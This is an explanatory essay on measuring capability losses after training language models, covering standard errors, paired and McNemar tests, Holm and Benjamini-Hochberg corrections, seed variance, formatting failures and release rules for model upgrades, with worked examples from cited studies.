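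GPT-5.5 wrote much shorter answers to math problems than GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting, so it may have failed some of them because it reasoned less, not because it was less skilled. Testing both models again at several effort levels would help separate the two explanations. Xu and Wu also collected answers from one model at a time, so a temporary fault in OpenAI's service could look like a difference between models.

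To find the cause, OpenAI could train two copies of the same checkpoint, changing only one part of the training, such as the share of math problems, and run the same 900 items on both. It could also test checkpoints saved during Sol's training to see when the format failures began to rise. Outsiders can't run either test because they have access only to the finished models.

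## Telling a real loss from noise or a formatting failure

A table of every score, unlike a mean alone, may include losses that aren't real. Gemma's scores fell on 11 of 18 benchmarks after math training. If training had changed nothing, each score would still be about as likely to fall as to rise, and 11 or more would fall about 24% of the time, so the number of losses is weak evidence of harm. To judge a particular loss, readers need to know how much the score varies by chance and whether the scoring program could read the answers.

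### How much a score varies by chance

Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving every problem in a benchmark and tries each one once. Its result on a problem is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers to n problems has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

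SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 30% of the 30 AIME problems, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured score of 30% is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 46%.

A change is the difference between two noisy scores, so its standard error is √(SE²before + SE²after). A change is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows roughly how large a change must be to reach that level.

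| Benchmark | Problems | Score | Standard error | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30% | 8.4 | 23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 70% | 3.6 | 10 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 40% | 3.5 | 10 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 5 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error under every score. It also warns that the usual formula for standard error fails when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the formula gave 0.44 points when the correct standard error was 1.34.

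Scores vary for two reasons. The model answers with some randomness, and the benchmark contains only some of the problems it could have contained. If a tester averages K answers per problem, then

variance of the score = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

where V_questions measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model, and V_answers measures how much its answers to the same problem vary. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_questions is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. With 30 such problems, the standard error is 9.1 points for one answer each and 5.4 for 32 answers each. Even unlimited answers would only reduce it to 5.3.

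That remaining noise matters only for claims about contest math in general. With 32 answers per problem, the noise in a score on these 30 problems is 1.3 points, all of it from the randomness of the answers. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, makes the same distinction. One model's scores varied by less than half a point over three runs, but the paper warns against using that figure to decide whether two models differ, since every run used the same items.

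### Why a mean is steadier

If the errors on m benchmarks are independent, the standard error of their mean is

SE_mean = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SEₘ²) / m

Suppose each change in a suite of 18 benchmarks has a standard error of 4 points. The mean change then has a standard error of 4/√18, or 0.94. If training lowered every score by 2 points, the loss would be half a standard error on each benchmark, too small to tell from noise, but 2.1 standard errors in the mean. The best statistical argument for averaging is that a mean can reveal a small, widespread loss that none of the separate scores could.

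A loss on one benchmark is easier to detect in that benchmark's own score than in the mean. A 10-point drop is 2.5 standard errors on the benchmark but lowers the mean by only 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

*SD-Search* (2026) trained a model that answers questions with a search engine five times, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. The average over all the benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across the five runs, but the paper advises caution about conclusions from any single benchmark, especially a small one.

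Averaging cancels out errors less well if they aren't independent. For example, if a model stops writing its answers in a readable form, many scores fall together and lower the mean.

### Comparing the same problems

The last column of the table above assumes that the two models took different tests. In fact, a model before and after training answers the same problems and tends to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the two results problem by problem and calculates the standard error from the differences:

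SE_paired = √(variance of the differences / n)

Suppose a model solves 115 of HumanEval's 164 problems before training and 100 afterwards, a loss of 9.1 points. The unpaired standard error of that change is 5.2 points, so the loss isn't significant on an unpaired test. But if the model failed 20 problems it had solved before and solved 5 it had failed, the paired standard error, which uses these per-problem changes, is 3.0 points. The loss is more than three times that, which makes it significant on a paired test.

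McNemar's test supports the same conclusion, using only the 25 problems whose results changed. If training had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then happen 0.4% of the time.

Pairing works best when combined with averaging over repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how large a difference between two typical models on HumanEval must be to be significant. In an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, it must be 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

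Readers usually have only the overall scores, but they can estimate the noise with a rule of thumb that Wang drew from comparing many pairs of models. With one answer per problem, the paired standard error of a difference between two scores is about the same as the standard error of a single score. In the ToolUse results of Cheng and colleagues, Qwen seems to have lost 8 prompts out of 97 and Gemma to have gained 9. By Wang's rule, both changes are slightly too small to be significant, so the clearest case of the two models moving in opposite directions could be chance.

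Qwen's results on each prompt could show whether its lower score is just noise. If it failed 8 prompts it had passed before and passed no new ones, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. If it failed 14 and passed 6 new ones, the p-value is 0.12. Both cases fit the published scores because each is a net loss of 8 prompts.

A loss that isn't significant may still be real, and a developer who reports "no significant loss" on a small benchmark has ruled out only a large one. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, even with no randomness in the answers. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the smallest difference a tester can detect that reliably is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and different settings for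 temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences weren't significant.

### Testing many benchmarks at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. With 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Half of the false alarms would be apparent gains, so the chance of at least one false loss is 1 − 0.975¹⁸, or 37%.

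*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the common practice of testing each dataset separately and counting the significant results. With 100 datasets and no real differences, this practice has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false claim.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares seven models using the Holm correction, a standard way to keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5% across several tests. The correction sorts the m p-values, the probabilities that tests such as McNemar's produce, from smallest to largest. It then checks the k-th smallest against 0.05/(m − k + 1) and stops at the first one above its threshold.

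The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from m tests and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m. It accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends the correction for exploratory work, where researchers don't want to miss too many real effects.

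Here is an invented suite of 18 benchmarks in which seven p-values are below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0115 | 0.0033 | 0.0111 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.0038 | 0.0167 |
| 7 | 0.0400 | 0.0042 | 0.0194 |

Seven changes count as real without a correction, three with the Holm correction, and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is slightly over its own limit, but that change still counts under Benjamini-Hochberg because the fifth-smallest is under its limit.

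Both corrections also discard some real differences. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have passed an uncorrected test. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so a paired test might still find these gaps significant.

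The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a safety score seems to have fallen, a false alarm means the developer has to run another test, while a missed loss could let a less safe model reach customers. In that case, it makes sense to use the less strict correction and collect fresh answers for every benchmark it flags.

### Repeated tests of the same model

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the noise directly by testing each of nine models 20 times on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but 15 is too high. If answers are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points on AIME's 30 problems, and the limit is lower on AMC's 40. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In their main results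 table, the standard deviations range from 0 to 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and are mostly below 2 on MATH500.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs on AIME and three on MATH500. Nine of the models had been trained with RL from the same small distilled model, which scored 28.7 on AIME 2024. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several math tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across benchmarks. It scored 37.0 on AIME 2024.

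But their main chart exaggerates the problem by comparing each model's average with the spread of the starting model's single runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. Measured against that smaller spread, another model, FastCuRL, also had a clear gain on AIME 2024. It scored 7.6 points above the starting model, or 3.7 standard errors, enough to remain significant after a Holm correction for all nine models.

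The same table contains an apparent loss that could easily be noise. L1-Exact, which its developers trained to write shorter answers, scored 4.3 points lower than the starting model on AIME 2024. That difference is 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction. L1-Exact equaled the starting model's score on AIME 2025 and scored 1.7 points higher on MATH500.

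RL on base models produced gains far larger than the noise. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3 to 79.4. Large losses are equally clear. In Li and colleagues' math-and-puzzles run, the HumanEval score fell 45 points, or about nine standard errors.

Test conditions can also create false losses. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the sampling temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Collecting more answers won't remove such a difference if the two models ran under different conditions.

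### Repeated training runs

Testing one trained model many times can show that this model got worse, but researchers have to repeat the training to find out whether the recipe makes models worse.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen3.6 model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 59,000 worked answers in Greek. They ran this training three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. All three models answered the same questions, always choosing the most likely next token, so the differences between their answers came from training.

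| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range in the mean was larger than almost every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew several conclusions. A researcher who had run only seed 43 would have reported a serious loss in logic.

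Part of that loss may come from a change in which answer the model tends to give. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a case where a different seed cut a model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model started answering "unknown" instead. Its accuracy on false and unknown statements did not change.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation of the mean score was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably. They did find one robust effect across 15 separately trained models. Those trained only on worked reasoning scored 6.9 points higher on average than those later trained on ordinary conversations as well.

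Other recipes are much steadier. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three RL runs from the same starting model scored 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for one recipe and 1.6 for another on the same trivia test. So seed noise measured in one experiment can't be used as the error bar for another.

Cheng and colleagues' single runs of Qwen and Gemma have no such error bar. Even with 1,024 answers per problem on CodeContests, we can't tell whether a second Gemma run would have the same loss.

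### Lost skill or lost format

Even a loss that recurs in every training run may have nothing to do with skill. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Significance tests can't detect this kind of error because it affects every run in the same way.

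Li and colleagues showed that format can have a large effect. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, then tested the trained model with three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The three were the template from training, the standard Qwen template, and the base template that some testing software uses for untuned models.

| Template | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights-and-Knaves | ZebraLogic |
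|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 68.40 | 60.37 | 51.80 | 94.29 | 30.69 |
| Qwen | 69.20 | 63.78 | 64.40 | 94.00 | 0.56 |
| Base | 72.80 | 60.98 | 3.00 | 31.29 | 16.18 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so the model can't have lost the ability to write MBPP programs in one row and regained it in another. Compared with its MBPP score of 64.80 before training, it seems to have lost 13 points with the training template and almost none with the Qwen template. Its HumanEval score stayed below the original 70.12 with every template, so a loss of skill is more plausible there, although a drop of 6 to 10 points on 164 problems could still be noise.

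No template was best on every test. The Qwen template raised the MBPP score but reduced the ZebraLogic score to almost zero. The instruct version of the model depended even more on its template, with MATH500 scores of 73.20, 1.80 and 3.20. A fair comparison therefore also needs the untrained model's scores with the same templates. Otherwise, the trained model's best of three scores is compared with a single score from the untrained model.

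Another check is to score only the answers in the requested format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for the Qwen model they released:

| Domain | Change, all answers | Change, readable answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Math | −9.6 | −0.2 |
| Commonsense | −6.6 | −4.0 |
| Logic | −5.3 | −3.2 |

Scoring only the readable answers removes nearly all of the math loss, but more than half of the other two losses remains. This method can overstate a model's score, because the model may miss the format mainly on hard problems, which leaves the easier ones in the score. The released model left out the requested line in 18.2% of its math answers. Its true math score would be 78.4 if all of those answers were wrong and 96.6 if all were right. The original model scored 92.9, so the readable answers alone can't rule out a real loss.

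Like Sol's failures on IFBench, formatting failures matter mainly to users whose software reads the answers. They also need a different remedy from lost skill. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a further round of RL to reduce the share of answers without the requested line from 24% to 2.5%. Restoring a lost skill would probably require new training data.

The easiest check is to count the answers the scoring program couldn't read, before and after training. If that number rises by about as much as the number of right answers falls, format is the likely cause. The count should include empty and cut-off replies, which are scored as wrong unless the tester removes them. Epoch AI found such replies when it ran models through outside providers.

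Testers can also rescore the existing answers with a more flexible program. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend one that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions instead of requiring an exact match. The program must suit the language of the answers too. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scoring program had read it as 17.5. The error, which would never have shown up in an English test, affected only 5 of 1,100 math answers.

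If rescoring doesn't restore the score, the next step is to run both models again with another template, a higher length limit or a few worked examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the model still has the skill. A simpler answer format can also lower the score by leaving the model no room to reason. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for only a letter on the logic questions, the original model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

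Reading the remaining wrong answers can help show whether the model lost skill. Code that runs but returns the wrong result is much better evidence of lost skill than code the scoring program couldn't find. Most of the failures behind Qwen3's losses on HumanEval after code training were of the first kind.

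## Reporting practices that show the trade-offs

Most of the checks above need information that an average leaves out. A paper on a training run can supply it in one table of scores, a few lines of text and a data file. Each element below shows something different that a mean can hide.

| What to report | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Every benchmark's score before and after training, with standard errors | Which scores got worse, and whether by more than the noise |
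| The number of scores that fell, and the largest fall | Many small losses or one severe loss behind a positive mean |
| Each domain's mean beside the overall mean | A gain that comes mostly from the domain with the most tests |
| The range of the mean change when leaving out each benchmark in turn | A gain that depends on a single test |
| Separate results for each base model | Opposite effects that cancel out in a pooled average |
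| A suite and weights chosen before training | Tests that researchers dropped or reweighted after seeing the results |
| Prompts, sampling settings and answer length limits | Changes that come from the test conditions |
| The result on every item | Problems the model used to solve and now fails |

Test settings belong on this list because a setting such as the limit on answer length can reverse a result. In the GSM8K check by Yu and colleagues, 16 of the 30 trained models beat their starting model with the short limit, but only 6 did with the long one. All five versions of Qwen2.5 went from a gain with the short limit to a loss with the long one.

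Researchers can preregister a benchmark suite by posting, in advance, a dated plan that lists the benchmarks, their weights and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Readers can then see whether the paper leaves out a planned benchmark. Researchers can still add tests later if they label them as additions.

### One experiment, reported both ways

Cheng and colleagues published all 18 scores for Qwen and Gemma, so their experiment can serve as an example. A summary by the mean would take one line: RL on math raised the average score by 5.3 points for Qwen and 1.2 points for Gemma. A compact report, printed next to the full list of scores, would look like this:

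| | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change, all 18 benchmarks | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| Math (4 tests) | +12.1 | +2.2 |
| Coding (3 tests) | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Knowledge and planning (5 tests) | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| General capabilities (6 tests) | +4.3 | +2.1 |
| Mean of the four domain changes | +5.5 | +1.1 |
| Scores that fell | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Largest fall | WildJailbreak, −8.4 | MC-TACO, −8.4 |
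| Mean change without any one benchmark | +3.2 to +6.1 | −0.3 to +1.7 |
| Training runs | 1 | 1 |
| Standard errors | missing | missing |

The mean for general capabilities rose in both models, but CoQA accounts for the whole gain. Gemma's other five scores in that domain all fell, by an average of 2.7 points. Qwen's other five fell by 3.2 points on average, although one of them, MC-TACO, rose. It is therefore worth recomputing each domain's mean, as well as the whole suite's, with each benchmark left out in turn.

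Averaging the two models' changes on each benchmark would hide even more. Only 5 of the 18 averages would be negative. The average for tool use would be a gain of half a point, although Qwen lost 8.2 points and Gemma gained 9.3.

A limit on answer length may explain some of Qwen's losses. Cheng and colleagues let the models write up to 32,768 tokens on most tests, but only 4,096 on ToolUse, Science and the two safety tests, which account for three of Qwen's six losses. If training made Qwen's answers longer, the lower limit may have cut some of them off, though its Science score rose under the same limit. Counting the cut-off answers before and after training would show whether this happened.

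The biggest omission is standard errors, though readers can estimate a few of them from benchmark size. CodeContests has 377 problems here, so by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of a change is about 2 points. By that estimate, Qwen's gain of 2.6 points and Gemma's loss of 3.4 are both smaller than two standard errors, so either could be noise.

### Showing hundreds of scores at once

Yu and colleagues reported 660 changes using one grid per model, with a row for each category of training data and a column for each benchmark. Gains are blue and losses are red. The color scale is centered on zero and identical in every grid, so a darker red always means a larger loss. They also outlined the largest gain and loss in each column, printed every number in an appendix and supplied the data as files.

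A reader can see that a column is blue for one model and red for another. The color chart by Cheng, Hao and colleagues compares the runs only with each other, so it can't show this.

Each cell in the grids averages three training runs, but Yu and colleagues don't give the spread between the runs. The colors also don't reflect the number of problems in each test. One problem is worth about 1 point on the medium-difficulty MATH test, which has 105 problems, and 0.04 points on ScienceQA, which has 2,224. Fading the cells whose changes are within the noise would fix this.

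### Release rules

A developer deciding whether to replace a model needs a release rule as well as a report. Under such a rule, the developer chooses certain benchmarks in advance and rejects the new model if its score on any of them is lower than the old model's by more than a set margin, no matter how much the mean rises.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that trains on problems it proposes itself. A new version must beat the current one on a paired test, and its accuracy may not drop by more than 5 points on the held-out problems of any earlier release. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, so developers can't get a model through by skipping a test it might fail.

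If we apply a 5-point margin to all 18 benchmarks in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen fails on five and Gemma on one. If we apply it only to IFEval and the two safety tests, Gemma passes all three and Qwen fails them all, although Qwen's mean gain is more than four times as large as Gemma's.

These verdicts treat the measured changes as exact. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare three ways of applying a margin to a noisy score. Let D be the measured change, M the margin and SE the standard error of the change. The new model passes if

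point estimate: D ≥ −M

no detected harm: D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −M

non-inferiority: D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −M

The second rule rejects a model only if the data show that it lost more than the margin, while the third accepts a model only if the data show that it did not. The factor 1.645 limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to 5%.

Suppose a developer allows a loss of 3 points on HumanEval and the standard error is 3.0 points, as in the earlier example where 25 of the 164 results changed. Assuming normally distributed errors, the three rules behave very differently:

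| Rule | Lowest change that passes | Chance that an unchanged model passes | Chance that a model that lost 6 points passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −3.0 | 84% | 16% |
| No detected harm | −7.9 | 99.6% | 74% |
| Non-inferiority | +1.9 | 26% | 0.4% |

About three times out of four, the "no significant loss" standard here accepts a model that lost twice the permitted amount. The noisier the test, the larger the losses it accepts, so a developer could get almost any model accepted by using a small enough benchmark.

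Correcting for multiple tests makes this worse, because each loss becomes harder to detect and more harmful models pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model whose true loss on one benchmark was 2.2 points, against a margin of 2. With 512 problems per benchmark, the no-detected-harm rule accepted the model 92.7% of the time with one benchmark and 99.7% with 32. The non-inferiority rule accepted it less than 3% of the time in both cases. The table above shows that the no-detected-harm rule also misses much larger losses than this one, which is only 0.2 points over the margin and would hardly matter in practice.

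### How the margin depends on the noise

The non-inferiority rule is safe but can be too strict to be useful. In the HumanEval example, it rejects an unchanged model 74% of the time with a 3-point margin, and would do so about 90% of the time with a 1-point margin.

For an unchanged model to have an 80% chance of passing, the margin must be at least (1.645 + 0.842) × SE, or about 2.5 standard errors. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) give a simple formula for the standard error when two models are equally accurate:

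SE = √(f / n)

Here n is the number of problems and f is the share on which exactly one of the two models is right. In the HumanEval example, f is about 15%. If it stays at 15%, the smallest workable margin shrinks as the benchmark grows:

| Problems | Standard error | Smallest workable margin |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A developer who can't accept a loss of more than 3 points in basic programming therefore needs about 1,000 problems, six times as many as HumanEval has. Averaging several answers per problem also reduces the noise. Reducing the rule's margin without improving the test only blocks good models.

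A rule that requires a model to pass a test on every one of several benchmarks needs no correction for multiple testing. A model that got worse on one benchmark is accepted only if it passes the test on that benchmark, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other benchmarks there are. But each added benchmark makes the rule more likely to reject a good model. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 18 independent tests, it passes all of them only 1.8% of the time. This is a good reason to choose a few important benchmarks and test models thoroughly on them.

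Zhang and colleagues also give a sample size that guarantees a result without assuming how widely the problem-by-problem differences spread. For right-or-wrong scores, K benchmarks and a true score that lies g above the limit, each benchmark needs at least

n = (2 / g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

problems, where α is the permitted chance of accepting a harmful model and β the chance of rejecting a good one. With 18 benchmarks, a 3-point margin, an unchanged model, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, that is about 33,000 problems per benchmark. Few developers could meet this standard. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small handwritten-digits dataset, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average.

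Developers also need fresh problems for the final test. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful checkpoints on the same problems and released any that passed. This procedure released a harmful model 97.5% of the time without a correction for the number of checkpoints, and 3.0% of the time with one. The simplest solution is to choose one checkpoint using development problems and test only that one on new problems.

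The rule should also compare each version with a fixed reference. If each version may score 3 points lower than the one before, five upgrades can lose 15 points without breaking the rule.

Customers can use release rules too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes them for companies whose provider updates a hosted model without changing its version number. It lists as an open problem how to set reliable thresholds for models whose answers are partly random. The formulas above help with a single benchmark of independent problems, but not with a long conversation or a task where one error causes the next.

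### What the guidelines ask for

Burnell and colleagues set out four guidelines in 2023. Researchers should break down results by features of the problems that might affect performance, and explain how they combined scores. Benchmark designers should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each item with its features. Researchers should publish every recorded result for each system on each item, ideally with separate results for each run. They should also publish information about the items so that others can do their own analyses.

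Following the first and third guidelines would expose most of the losses in the experiments described here. Item labels would help expose the rest. SuperGPQA's designers labeled its questions by difficulty, and without those labels readers could not have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was on easy questions.

In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* by the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that measure advanced AI. The document recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any ties to the developer.

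The guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 may therefore be no better. That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but on a larger test a paired comparison can detect a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

The AAIMES guidance has no advice on combining benchmarks, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still report a mean that hides a loss.

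### A shared format for results

Guidelines are easier to follow when there is a standard format for the information, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one. Each record contains who produced a result, which model they tested, how they ran it, the settings, and the scores with their uncertainty. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for each item. Contributors may leave fields blank, and programs automatically convert the output of three widely used testing tools to the format.

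Test settings can change a score a great deal. Two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the MMLU benchmark were 63.7 and 48.8, and the testers had used different software to run it.

Readers can find errors in item-level files that they could not find from scores alone. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared each item with the official results. On one benchmark, the two sets of results covered different examples, although both came from the same recipe. On another, the official answers from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero. Someone who compared a newly trained Pythia with that official score could have mistaken the effect of a repaired test for a gain in skill.

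### What published results leave out

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the format, also audited how people report results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule in these results, 96.5% lacked a record of at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the answer length limit from 95.6%.

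Developers documented their tests less fully than outside testers did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers documented none of the basic settings, while outside testers documented 16.6% on average. Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare results from different organizations in 181 cases, and 52% of these differed by more than the 5% threshold.

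Reports on the same database can give very different impressions depending on how they average. Batzner and colleagues found that 27% of records named the service that ran the model when each of 31 source formats counted equally, but only 2% did when each result counted equally. The large sources evidently document less than the small ones. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that model providers identified the service 2% of the time and disclosed the temperature less than 25% of the time. Readers can't compare these two figures, because the first counts every result equally and the second seems to count every format equally.

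Some of the gaps may be in the database rather than in the original papers. Cheng and colleagues give their temperature and length limits in an appendix, which a program that collects scores from tables could easily miss. The audit also found no links to preregistered plans, perhaps partly because the field for them is part of the new format and nobody had filled it in yet.

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems built from language models. They found no controls for randomness, such as fixed seeds, in 75% of the papers, and no record of the intermediate steps in 61%. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the missing information was never published.

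### Objections to fuller reports

A long table makes selective quotation easier, since the author can quote the best rows and a critic the worst. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting audits of AI systems, warns that even rigorous evaluations can mislead when companies report them selectively. Burnell and colleagues add that small groups of items produce chance findings, and they recommend using large and varied benchmarks, correcting for multiple comparisons and listing the important features in advance.

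Authors who publish only the mean can still select results, because they have seen every score and the reader can't check the choice. It would be better to agree on what goes in the abstract, such as the mean change, the number of scores that fell and the largest fall. Authors can also say how many comparisons they made, since successes look more impressive when the total is left out. Yu and colleagues report that a small mixture of training data beat both its best component and the full dataset in 27 of the 198 cases they looked at, and they call the finding exploratory.

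Repeated training runs cost money, and no reporting practice can replace them. A group that can afford only one run can say so and claim only that this particular model got worse. Most of the other elements cost little because the scores and item results already exist. Sharing them also saves others money. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the shared database would cost up to $370,000, even without agent tests, reasoning models or repeated runs.

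Testers can also shorten the tests by dropping items whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro almost in half this way and kept most of the items whose results did change. The shorter test is useful for detecting a decline, but its score isn't comparable with an ordinary MMLU-Pro score.

A more serious objection is that published test items may end up in training data. Burnell and colleagues want information about every item to be public, while the AAIMES Network wants evaluators to keep a large part of each test private. It points out that a developer could use published items to generate similar training problems without copying them. For tests about weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends describing how the questions were written and showing the questions only to vetted recipients.

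When benchmark questions are private, evaluators can still publish the result for each one under an anonymous item number. Anyone could then run a paired test without seeing the questions. Marking unreadable answers separately would show how much of a loss came from formatting. Readers still couldn't examine the wrong answers to see what the model had lost, so an independent reviewer would need access to the private items.

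Finally, people choosing a model can first reject every candidate that fails a release rule on the benchmarks they care about most, then rank the rest by a mean weighted for their own work. Suppose a developer wants to use Qwen and allows a loss of up to 5 points on IFEval. RL on math lowered the IFEval score by 6.6 points and RL on math and code lowered it by 9.5, so the developer rejects both trained models and keeps the original, even though the mean rose by 5.3 and 9.0 points. A developer who doesn't need strict instruction following could drop that condition and would probably choose the model trained on math and code.

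Each user can make this choice only if the individual scores are available, but not everyone has to read them. Reuel and colleagues' system shows a short plain-language summary by default, and readers who want the settings and the differences between test setups can open a detailed view of the same records.
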